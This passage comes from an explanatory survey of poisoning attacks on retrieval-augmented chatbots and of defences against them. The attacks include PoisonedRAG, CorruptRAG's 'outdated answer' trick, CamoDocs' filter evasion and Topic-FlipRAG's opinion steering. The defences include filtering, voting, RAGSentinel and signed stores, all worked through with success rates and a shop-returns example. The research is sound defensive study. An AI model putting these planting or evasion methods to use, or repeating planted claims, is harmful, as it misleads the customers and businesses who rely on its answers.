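*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four other defences in ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy from any of them. Together they added 4.5% to the amount of text the model processed. But a filter that judged notes as they were retrieved withheld at least one note from 14.9% of questions, and an audit found good grounds for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. A provenance check did no harm because every message came from a user, so it had nothing to block. Motwani's figures are a better guide for an assistant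 that reads outside documents.

### Expiry, deletion and separate memories

In Motwani's test, outside notes expired after 20 sessions, which removed genuine details along with planted ones. Expiry offers little protection against an attacker who, as Dong and colleagues note, can write a false record just before the victim asks a question. Expiry can also erase what the user said. When the software merged a user's statement with an outside note, the merged note took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date, and the assistant then had to ask for the same detail again. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests without asking when it had labels but no enforcement, compared with 100% when it had no defence.

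Most assistants let users view and delete their saved notes, and Microsoft recommends doing so regularly. Microsoft gives no figures on how many people check their notes or would recognise a false entry. Deleting one note may leave behind others that the assistant derived from it. Motwani's software can withdraw a source together with everything it influenced, much as a truth maintenance system withdraws conclusions, but only if the assistant kept the record of the source when summarising.

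Giving each user a separate memory blocks the simplest form of MINJA, because one user's false record no longer reaches another. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but they did not measure how well separate memories protect users. Separate memories would not stop the website buttons, which write to the reader's own memory.

### Learning from corrections

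A shop's chatbot also has to separate what customers say from what is true. Customers know their own shoe size but may be wrong about the returns policy, or lie to get a refund. The chatbot could save "The customer believes returns are open for 90 days" and still look up the policy page whenever the question comes up. Motwani's experiment does not test this, because it treats everything the user says as true.

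The strictest rule would be to save nothing that the shop cannot verify. This would keep out most planted notes, but it would also prevent the chatbot from learning from corrections. If a customer writes that they have moved, the shop may have no document that confirms it, and the chatbot would keep giving the old address for deliveries. It could instead repeat the new address, ask the customer to confirm it, and save it with the date. If a customer writes that the returns period is now 60 days, the chatbot can check the policy page instead of saving the claim.

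## Poisoned documents in the knowledge base, 2024–2026

Checking a customer's claim against the policy page helps only if the page is genuine. If a dishonest seller has planted a page that rules out returns after 14 days, the chatbot can report that page accurately and still give a false answer.

Since 2024, researchers have studied how many poisoned pages an attacker needs and what they must contain. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

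### Two conditions for a planted passage

A planted passage works only if it meets two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) set out in *PoisonedRAG*:

- Retrieval condition: the retriever ranks the passage among the top k for the question, where k is the number of passages it returns.
- Generation condition: the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the passage.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the customer's question would rank very high but contain no false claim for the model to adopt, while a page that states the claim in ordinary prose may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text, one for each condition. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first piece is the question itself, because it is the closest possible match. A language model writes the second piece, a false statement of about 30 words,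 and the attacker's software tests whether a model that reads only this statement gives the false answer. Producing a statement that worked took fewer than three attempts on average.

The researchers also planted each piece separately. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of real questions that people typed into Google:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
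|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the attack succeeded every time even with no question in front of the false statement. A planted page can therefore work without containing the customer's exact words.

### Five planted passages among five retrieved

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three collections. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers planted five passages supporting it. The retriever returned five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer. Without an attack, this system answered 70–83% of the questions correctly.

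| Collection | Genuine passages | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

With seven other models, including GPT-4, the attack success rates were 88–98%. Software counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The researchers also checked five models' Natural Questions replies by hand and found similar rates.

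The size of the collection hardly matters to an attacker who plants five passages among millions, because the model receives only the five that rank highest. Suppose the shop's genuine returns page has a similarity score of 0.82 for a customer's question, and the attacker's five pages score between 0.86 and 0.90. The genuine page comes sixth, so the model never receives it. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model received about one genuine passage for every five questions. The prompt's instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model could not find the answer did not help, because the planted passages contained an answer.

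The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how easily a model believes a falsehood when it also has the truth in front of it. The appendix to an earlier version, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), is more informative because it varies how many of the five retrieved passages are planted. For Natural Questions, the results were:

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

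A single false passage prevailed over four genuine ones nearly half the time. This can happen because a genuine passage may be on the right subject without containing the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to examine the top five passages for 50 of these questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three passages supported the correct answer. Two planted passages are therefore often enough to match or outnumber the passages that contradict them.

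Retrieving more passages dilutes the false ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, the five planted ones made up a tenth of what the model read, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high, probably because many of the 45 genuine passages did not contain the correct answer.

The attack has little effect on questions the attacker did not target. Among 1,000 such questions, the model received planted passages for 0.3%, and none of its answers changed. A developer who tests the chatbot on a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

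### One passage that calls the others outdated

An employee might notice five new pages on the same narrow question. Zhang and colleagues developed an attack, CorruptRAG, that plants only one passage per question. The passage repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information.

This changes how the model interprets the genuine passages next to it. If the planted page describes the 60-day returns period as an old rule that many documents still mention, a genuine page with "60 days" looks like one of those documents. The planted page explains the contradiction, so the model does not have to overlook it.

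In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as connected prose to try to change the answers to related questions too. A passage that only gives a wrong answer to "What century do we live in?" may not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?", but a coherent false account could change both.

The table shows success rates on Natural Questions when each attack could plant one passage and the retriever returned five.

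| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 94% | 93% |

Retrieving up to 30 passages instead of five made little difference to the attack's success. Additional genuine passages can outweigh an ordinary false one, but a CorruptRAG passage discredits all of them. The attack still worked when single words such as "outdated" or "latest" were deleted from the planted passage, so a filter that looks for one of these words would be easy to evade.

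The attack is hard to counter because an honest update, such as "60 days, replacing the earlier limit of 30", has the same form as a false one. A model cannot distinguish the manager's update from the dishonest seller's by the text alone.

CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, but an attacker targeting a public chatbot can easily get it by asking the chatbot.

### Planted documents that resemble ordinary ones

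PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both copy the targeted question into the planted text. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, found that a simple filter that removes passages closely matching the question's wording cut both attacks' success rates to below 12%. The filter removed few genuine passages from their collections, but on a shop's website it might also remove the FAQ page.

Planted passages leave another trace. If they all lie close to the question in the retriever's embedding space, they also lie close to one another, and software can look for such a cluster. Jung and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot avoid this entirely. Let q be the question's embedding, x₁ to xₙ the embeddings of the n planted passages, and c their average. Then

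(1/n) Σ ‖xⱼ − q‖² = (1/n) Σ ‖xⱼ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖².

The left side is the passages' mean squared distance from the question. The first term on the right measures their spread around their own average. Since the last term cannot be negative, the spread cannot exceed the mean squared distance. An attacker who wants a spread of 0.5 therefore has to accept a mean squared distance of at least 0.5. Passages farther from the question tend to rank lower, so spreading them out to hide the cluster makes the retrieval condition harder to meet.

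CamoDocs, published in August 2026, has this drawback. A language model drafts several ordinary passages about the subject and several false ones. Software cuts each draft in half and joins each ordinary half to a false half, without adding the question. It then leaves the false halves unchanged and makes up to 30 word replacements in each ordinary half to push the embeddings apart, favouring replacements that keep the text readable.

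Jung and colleagues planted ten such documents per question, retrieved five, and tested the attack against each of seven defences. On HotpotQA, the attack's average success rate was 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 44.8% and 42.6% for PoisonedRAG. Both models are small, and the result may not extend to the largest models of 2026.

The advantage did not extend to the other two collections. With three open-weight models, CamoDocs averaged 32–35% on Natural Questions and 25–26% on MS MARCO, while PoisonedRAG averaged 42–46% on both. Judging by the equation, fewer CamoDocs documents may have reached the top five because they lacked the question's wording. CamoDocs is therefore most useful against a system that checks for that wording.

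People can also tell these documents from ordinary ones more easily than software can. One example from Jung and colleagues is a passage about a musician with the names of unrelated software products in the middle of its sentences. An employee who read it would probably delete it. A short, well-written lie is likely to last longer than such a passage on a site where someone reads every new page.

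### From one question to a whole topic

An attacker may care more about the overall impression left by many answers than about any single one. A competitor, for example, might want the shop's chatbot to give negative answers about a kettle whether customers ask about its safety, noise or price. The attacker does not know the exact questions in advance, so they need a few documents that rank well for many of them.

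In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on more than 80 controversial topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on both sides. For each topic, GPT-4o generated up to 40 questions that a user might ask. The attacker selected five documents on the desired side of the debate, and a language model edited up to a fifth of each one to mention the points in those questions. Software then added to each document a short string of words that raised its score in a publicly available ranking model.

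The attack moved the chosen documents up the ranking in 75–79% of cases when the system used that ranking model, and in 42–52% of cases with three retrievers the attacker did not know. An attacker can narrow this gap by studying the system. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack on opinions in which the attacker sends the chatbot many questions, observes which documents it retrieves, and builds a copy of the retriever to practise on.

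Gong and colleagues scored each answer 0 if it opposed the proposition, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported it. They measured how far the score moved from that of the original answer. Without an attack, repeated answers differed by 0.24–0.25 points on average. With the attack, they differed by 0.48–0.50, an increase of 0.24–0.26. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, added 0.09–0.14.

An average increase of a quarter of a point is modest, equivalent to one answer in four moving from neutral to one side. The measure ignores direction, so it would count an answer that moved the wrong way. But the researchers chose the five least relevant documents on each topic. In another test with a Llama model, using the five most relevant documents raised the increase from 0.37 to 0.44.

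The researchers also tested the effect on people by having 54 students ask a chatbot about two topics, with three rounds of questions on each. Half of the students used a poisoned system. All of them then rated their own opinions from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour).

| Proposition | Side the attacker favoured | Unpoisoned system | Poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should become vegetarian | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
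| Humans should colonise space | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The groups differed by 16 and 17 percentage points in the directions the attacker wanted. Each group had 27 students, and ratings were taken only after the conversations, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

An answer that gives only one side's arguments can mislead even if everything in it is true, so fact-checking may not catch it. Few defences address this. In their survey, Xu and colleagues counted 31 works on attacks with broad targets, such as all future questions about a topic or as many private records as possible, but only 2 on defences against them. Only 1 of the 15 works on evaluation in the survey focused on such attacks.

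### What the attacker has to know and be able to do

The most important assumption behind these success rates is that the attacker can write to the knowledge base. Zou, Zhang, Jung and their colleagues all inserted their passages directly into research collections, without having to get them past an editor, so the rates apply only once a passage is in place. If one planted page in ten survived until the chatbot's software copied it, an attack with a 97% success rate would work in about 10% of attempts.

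The attacker also has to anticipate the question, though not its exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each targeted question five times, and the passages written for the original wording still succeeded in 79–93% of cases. An attacker can easily guess questions about returns, since many customers ask them.

Most experiments used a simple system that retrieves passages once and answers from them. More elaborate systems were harder to attack but still vulnerable. Two designs that assess the retrieved passages before relying on them gave the attacker's answer to 70–87% of questions, and an agent that planned its own searches did so for 52–72%. The planted passages were relevant to the questions, which is mainly what such designs check.

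The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones are also vulnerable. Jung and colleagues added a reranker, a common component of company systems, and tested two recent models on HotpotQA. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 61.3% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 62.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. CorruptRAG's single passage succeeded on 82.4% and 48.8%, in that order. Success also depends on the retriever. CamoDocs had an average success rate of 60.8% with the researchers' default retriever but 41.0% with one from OpenAI.

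All these tests used questions about public facts, which may be in a model's training data. A small shop's returns policy is probably not in that data, so the model has less to check a planted policy against.

How far the assumptions hold depends on where a chatbot's documents come from:

| Assumption | Company wiki | Public wiki | Locked store |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can add or change a page | Yes, for anyone with editing rights or a stolen account | Yes, until an editor reverses the change | Only by deceiving or impersonating an approver, or by being one |
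| The attacker can guess the question | Usually | For popular questions | Usually, if the chatbot serves the public |
| Few genuine passages contradict the planted one | Often, since a policy may have only one page | Less often for well-known facts | Often |

A company wiki may be the easiest target for an insider. Many employees can edit it, coworkers may not review the changes, and a rule that appears on only one page has little else to back it up if someone plants a false notice. Zou and colleagues mention such an insider but did not test the attack on a real company's wiki, so it is unclear how quickly coworkers would notice. An outsider would first need an account or another way to get text into the knowledge base, such as a support form whose messages the software indexes automatically.

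Anyone can try to edit a public wiki, but many volunteers watch the popular pages. Even so, planted text only has to be online when the chatbot's software copies the page, and it stays in the copy after an editor removes it from the site. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The size of such a source offers little protection, since five planted passages per question succeeded in 91–100% of cases in a 21-million-passage copy of Wikipedia like the one Lewis and colleagues used.

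In a locked knowledge base, a few people approve each document before the chatbot can use it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that strict controls or manual review would make their attack harder. The model is still just as likely to repeat a false document that gets in, so the protection depends almost entirely on the approvers. They would probably reject a passage full of misplaced product names, but a short notice that the returns period has changed looks routine, and they would have to ask the manager whether it is true.

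## Filtering and voting on retrieved passages, 2024–2026

If an approver accepts a false notice about the returns period, the chatbot's software may still prevent it from affecting the answer. After the search, the software can remove passages that look suspicious or limit the influence of any single passage. Neither measure requires control over who writes the documents, so developers can also use them with a public wiki.

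### Filters for unusual text

The simplest filters look for text that reads unnaturally. They use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has n tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If every token in a passage has a probability of 1/20, the passage's perplexity is 20. Random strings of words have far higher perplexity. The software discards every passage whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

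Filtering out passages that a language model scores as improbable can catch attacks that add meaningless strings to a passage to raise its rank. But if a shop accepts returns for 60 days, the false sentence "You can return any item within 14 days" is about as predictable as the true one. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, point out that false passages written by language models are often more fluent than genuine web text. A strict threshold could therefore remove the shop's own hastily written notices and keep the false passages.

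Another filter flags embeddings of unusual length. An attacker can raise a passage's score by making its embedding longer, but only if the retriever's similarity measure depends on length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker has no reason to produce the unusual lengths this filter detects when the retriever uses that measure.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven attacks are meant to make the chatbot give a particular false answer, and the other six are meant to make it refuse to answer. In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini answered 100 targeted questions for each type of attack, using the five passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question. The table shows how some defences did on Natural Questions against PoisonedRAG and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG,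 the attack that calls the correct answer outdated.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: attack success | PoisonedRAG: correct answers | CorruptRAG: attack success | CorruptRAG: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Rephrasing the question before the search | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
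| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

Without an attack, the undefended system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

The perplexity and length filters changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the documents, which makes it hard to find a threshold that separates genuine passages from planted ones. Rephrasing the question didn't help much either, because the new wording still retrieves the planted passage. The perplexity filter worked better against an attack that uses a machine-optimised string to make the chatbot refuse to answer, lowering its success rate on HotpotQA from 100% to 57%.

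### Filters that compare passages

TrustRAG, the most successful defence in the table, clusters the retrieved passages by the similarity of their embeddings. It looks for the trace that CamoDocs is designed to hide and removes the passages that look planted. The model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

However, the low attack success rates are misleading. Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that it often removed all the retrieved passages, even when every one was genuine. Without any passages, a chatbot cannot repeat a planted one, but it has to answer from memory.

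Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They added five correct passages per question to the knowledge base, which raised the undefended system's accuracy without an attack to 98%. TrustRAG's accuracy under the various attacks stayed about the same, at only 65–76%. A model's memory is a reasonable fallback for questions about public facts, but not about one shop's returns policy.

TrustRAG may need more passages to compare. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it on three small models, with ten retrieved passages, one of them planted. Without an attack, TrustRAG's accuracy stayed within seven percentage points of the undefended system's. Attacks on TrustRAG succeeded 7–27% of the time, more often than in the benchmark, but attacks on the undefended system succeeded 24–65% of the time.

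TRIS, the system that Bin Munir and colleagues developed, combines three filters:

- A clustering filter computes new embeddings with a second model, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- A wording filter removes passages whose first 20 tokens closely match the question.
- A consistency filter has a language model answer the question from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update.

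The researchers planted five passages per question and retrieved 50. Together, the clustering and wording filters lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The wording filter accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate to 4% on Natural Questions by itself. It checks each passage separately, so an attacker cannot overwhelm it by planting more copies. In a small test with up to 20 planted passages per question, the attack's success rate stayed at 4%.

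The attacker can evade the wording filter by paraphrasing the question. On average, 4.97 of the five paraphrased passages reached the top 50, and the wording filter removed almost none of them. The attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Turning on the consistency filter lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it added 16–19 seconds per question.

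The consistency filter depends on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, the filter removed nothing. It would probably also remove nothing on questions about a small shop's returns policy. CorruptRAG could exploit the filter's exception for legitimate updates, since its planted passages imitate updates, but the tests did not include that attack.

Bin Munir and colleagues used a second embedding model for clustering because they expected passages written to fool one model to stand out in another's embeddings. To test this, they also clustered with the retriever's own model, and attack success did not change significantly.

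*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes other filters that look for passages with unusually strong influence on the answer. In a small knowledge base, strong influence is a doubtful sign of poisoning, because if a shop has only one page about returns, that page should determine the answer to a question about them.

### One answer from each passage

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore change only the answer based on it. The method does not try to identify which passage was planted.

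Voting can keep a few false passages from determining the chatbot's answer. Suppose the retriever finds ten passages about a return policy, and the model answers from each one separately. It answers "60 days" from seven passages and "30 days" from two, and abstains on the last because it contains no answer. The chatbot then replies "60 days", since that answer has the most votes.

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who replaces m passages does the most damage by removing m votes for the leader and adding m for the runner-up. The leader still wins if

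n₁ − m > n₂ + m,

which is the same as

n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

Promoting an answer with fewer votes than the runner-up would not help the attacker, because it starts further behind.

In the example, "60 days" has 7 votes against 2, a lead of 5. Replacing two passages can reduce this to 5 votes against 4, so "60 days" still wins, but replacing three can make it 4 against 5, and "60 days" may lose. The calculation assumes that the model answers the same way each time it reads the same passage.

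A chatbot has certified robustness when a proof shows that its answer stays acceptable as long as no more than a stated number of passages are corrupted. Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose answers are correct and provably stay correct. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but the correct answer leads by at least three votes on only 50 of them, its certified accuracy against one replaced passage is 50%. Its accuracy under a real attack may be higher, because the attacker may not replace the most damaging passage.

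Voting works well for answers such as "yes" and "no", but it would count "60 days", "within 60 days" and "You have 60 days to return it" as three different answers. RobustRAG can count keywords instead. It extracts them from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and uses them to produce the final answer. If a keyword must appear in at least two answers, a single planted passage cannot get "14" accepted. That passage might still push out a genuine one and leave "60" with too little support. A proof for this method has to cover every set of keywords that could result from an attack.

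The voting threshold greatly affects RobustRAG's performance. Bin Munir and colleagues first tested the system with a majority rule and reported that it answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. In a smaller test with 30 questions, a threshold of 0.2 gave 66.7% correct answers and an attack success rate of 3.3%. The majority rule gave 53.3% correct answers in the smaller test, and the researchers could not explain why it did so much better than in the first. They used a simplified method to extract keywords, so the original system might perform differently.

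In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, RobustRAG lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 62% to 31% and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 26%. The larger reduction for CorruptRAG makes sense because RobustRAG has the model read each passage separately, so a planted passage cannot discredit the others.

Two other defences in the benchmark let the model read all the passages together and weigh them against its own knowledge. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG has it write down what it knows and merge this with the passages. The CorruptRAG attack still succeeded on 62% of the questions against InstructRAG and 69% against AstuteRAG.

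Reading passages separately makes it harder to combine facts. In the kettle example, neither the price nor the free-shipping threshold answers the customer's question alone. When Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG without an attack, it correctly answered 55–57% of HotpotQA questions, which require several facts, while a plain pipeline correctly answered 71–76%. RobustRAG also took about 2.4–3.6 seconds per question, compared with half a second for the plain pipeline, because the model must produce many answers instead of one.

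### Weighting sources by reliability

If every passage gets an equal vote, a forum comment has as much influence as a manager's returns policy. Tran and colleagues describe two methods from 2025, RA-RAG and ReliabilityRAG, that account for source reliability when selecting evidence. ReliabilityRAG also represents the passages as a graph and looks for a consistent majority. In such a graph, software could link each pair of contradictory passages and then search for a large group with no links between its members.

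Weights change the arithmetic of the vote. Let W₁ and W₂ be the total weights behind the leading answer and the runner-up. If an attacker adds m passages, each with a weight of at most w, and these push out passages worth d from the leader's total, the leader still wins if

W₁ − W₂ > m × w + d.

Suppose the shop gives its policy page a weight of 1 and each forum comment a weight of 0.1. Nine planted comments then have a total weight of 0.9, so the policy page's answer wins the vote. But if the comments rank high enough to push the policy page out of the retrieved passages, its weight does not count. A method called RAGRank addresses this by including a source's authority in the retrieval score.

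The shop can set these weights itself because it knows which page its manager maintains. With unfamiliar sources, software may have to estimate reliability, for example from how often a source agrees with others. But sources that repeat the same errors will also agree with one another, and may all get high weights. A high weight also makes a source more attractive to attackers. In the example, someone who can edit the policy page has as much influence as ten people who write comments.

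### RAGSentinel's certificate

RAGSentinel, published in August 2026, has a different kind of proof. A separate model reads the question alone and then once with each passage. Each reading produces a list of numbers, and the software calculates how much each passage changed them. It limits unusually large changes and then subtracts the average change, because passages on the same topic, such as returns, shift the numbers in a similar way. The remainder should mainly reflect each passage's claim.

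RAGSentinel then finds the centre of these remainders using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It doesn't use an ordinary average because one extreme value can shift an average a long way. For example, the average of 60, 60, 61 and 14 is 48.75, while the geometric median is 60.

Each passage gets a score based on its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours. The chatbot's model then receives only the passages with the lowest scores, at most half of those retrieved.

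Quan and colleagues prove that this selection contains only genuine passages if the following conditions hold, with limits that their theorem specifies:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.
- The remainders of the genuine passages are similar to one another.
- The remainder of every planted passage is far enough from that of every genuine one.

The theorem's guarantee holds only under strict conditions. Because the software subtracts the average, the remainders add up to zero. With one planted passage among ten, the conditions then imply that the distance between any two genuine passages must be at most 8% of the distance between the planted passage and the centre of the genuine ones. Real search results may often exceed this limit, since some passages contain the answer and others only mention the subject. The filter can still work in those cases, but the theorem doesn't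 guarantee it.

The shop also cannot check these conditions for a given question, because it would have to know which passages are planted. With a vote, the software can count the winning answer's lead and calculate how many passages could be replaced without changing the answer.

In tests with one planted passage among ten, RAGSentinel held attack success rates to 3–11%, compared with 24–65% without a defence and 3–40% with RobustRAG. The tests covered three small models, three collections of questions and three types of attack, but did not include CorruptRAG. RAGSentinel took about one second per question. Attackers who knew how the filter worked, but could not query its separate model, had only slightly more success.

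The loss in accuracy depended on the model. With Mistral-7B, RAGSentinel matched the plain pipeline's 82% on unpoisoned MS MARCO questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 86% to 72% on those questions and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA. Discarding half of the passages probably removes some that the model needs.

The defence also weakened as planted passages approached half of the total. When two of ten passages were planted, the attack success rate stayed below 14%. When four were planted, which the theorem still allows, the attacker's answer was more common than the correct one.

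### Four designs with the same model

Changing how a chatbot reads its passages can protect it even without a dedicated filter. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted one passage per question and compared four designs that all used GPT-5-mini:

- The plain pipeline reads ten passages at once.
- The agent can search again with different wording and open individual documents.
- The debate system gives ten passages to ten copies of the model, which discuss their answers before another copy writes the reply.
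- The recursive system collects all the passages from relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600. The model writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself to examine parts of the collection.

Korn used 921 questions whose top ten passages included at least one with the correct answer. The attacks used either a plain false passage or the rewritten version of CorruptRAG.

| Design | Correct answers, nothing planted | Attack success, plain false passage | Attack success, CorruptRAG |
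|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The attack success rates cover only questions that each design answered correctly without an attack. The rates for the plain false passage also exclude questions for which the system did not retrieve that passage.

The recursive system resisted CorruptRAG best, but it also read far more genuine text, and one planted passage among 2,600 has much less influence than one among ten. Korn could not separate this effect from the benefit of comparing passages step by step. The recursive system was also too slow for most shops' customers, with a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the plain pipeline.

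The agent is a more practical improvement, especially against ordinary mistakes such as an outdated page, because it can search again and find other passages that contradict the false one. It was less successful when the planted passage already described those other passages as outdated. Under CorruptRAG, the agent repeated wording from the attack, such as "outdated" or "latest data", in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the plain pipeline.

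In the debate system, CorruptRAG was hardly more effective than a plain false passage. Each copy of the model starts with one passage, so the planted text has no other passages beside it to discredit, much as in RobustRAG. But even with nothing planted, 41.4% of the system's replies were non-answers, most of which listed several possibilities without choosing one. Korn rebuilt the system with a different model from the original, which may explain some of its weakness.

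Listing possibilities also affects the debate system's attack success rate. Korn counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained the false answer and did not settle on the correct one. Across all 921 questions, CorruptRAG succeeded 478 times by this measure, but the system gave a clearly wrong answer only 14 times. Nearly all the other successes were therefore undecided replies that mentioned the attacker's answer. For a shop, "either 14 or 60 days" is less harmful than "14 days", especially if the software passes such cases to an employee. But if the chatbot also failed to answer two in five ordinary questions, customers would have little reason to use it.

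All these figures are for attackers who did not adapt their passages to the chatbot's design. An attacker who knew that a chatbot used debate could write a passage that gives better arguments to the copy of the model assigned to it.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting protects the leading answer, even if it is false. Suppose a shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days but updates only two of its nine help pages. The chatbot then counts seven votes for 30 days and two for 60, and the mathematical guarantee, though still valid, protects the outdated answer. If an employee corrects two more pages, 30 days still wins by 5 to 4. A filter that removes outliers could make this worse by discarding the updated pages.

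A vote also gives little protection when only one source is right. If one passage supports the correct answer and the others contain no answer, the correct answer leads by only one vote. The guarantee holds against one replaced passage only when the lead is more than two votes, so here it does not cover even a single planted passage. Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer for most of their questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

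Adding correct passages makes voting more effective. In tests, adding five per question cut CorruptRAG's success rate against RobustRAG from 26% to 8% and raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 72%. Even without a defence, adding five passages cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 50%, and adding 30 cut it to 20%. However, each added passage began with the question, a technique attackers also use to rank highly. A shop that published 30 versions of its returns policy would also have to update all of them whenever the policy changed.

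Votes are most informative when the sources are independent. Suppose nine sources each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If eight of them copied the ninth, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though the vote is always unanimous. The software would then report a lead of nine votes and certify that the answer would stay the same if any four sources were replaced.

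Copies can arise without an attacker, because websites repeat one another's mistakes and a retriever may return several chunks of the same page, each counted as a separate vote. An attacker can also post the same false claim from five accounts. Deleting passages with identical wording would not stop this, because the attacker can use a language model to word the claim in five different ways. The software could instead allow one vote per author, but it would need a reliable record of who wrote each passage and where its claim came from.

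## Protecting stored documents and instructions, 2025–2026

A shop can reliably track who wrote each passage by recording the author when a page enters the knowledge base. It can also require someone to approve the page at that point, which keeps out many false pages that filters and votes would otherwise have to catch.

### A returns page in a protected store

Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days. An employee submits a new page, but the software does not let employees publish their own pages. Only the manager responsible for returns can approve it, after reading the exact text. A dishonest seller could still submit a page that rules out returns after 14 days, but the chatbot could not use it unless the manager approved it.

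Once the manager approves the new page, the software computes its fingerprint, also called a hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a number usually written as 64 characters. Replacing "60" with "14" produces a completely different fingerprint, and the method is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

An intruder who can edit the page might also replace the stored fingerprint, so the manager digitally signs the fingerprint. The manager creates the signature with a private key, which nobody else has, and the chatbot's software checks it with the matching public key. Without the private key, an intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered page.

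The old 30-day page also has a valid signature, so an intruder could try to put it back. To prevent this, the signed record includes a version number, and the software rejects any version older than the one it already has. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a way to update offline devices with signed packages that include this protection. With these packages, one key is enough to add passages, but changing existing ones requires signatures from several editors.

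Next, the software cuts the page into passages and computes their embeddings. Kapelinski and Kreutz, in *RAGtrap*, propose creating a signed record for every passage at this stage. For the shop, such a record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Passage | Returns page, passage 3 |
| Original location | Staff folder for shop policies |
| Supplier | Customer service department |
| Fingerprint | 82604b5b… |
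| Results of automatic filters | Nothing suspicious |
| Time of storage | August 4, 2026, 05:38 |
| Signature | f90d7ba9… |

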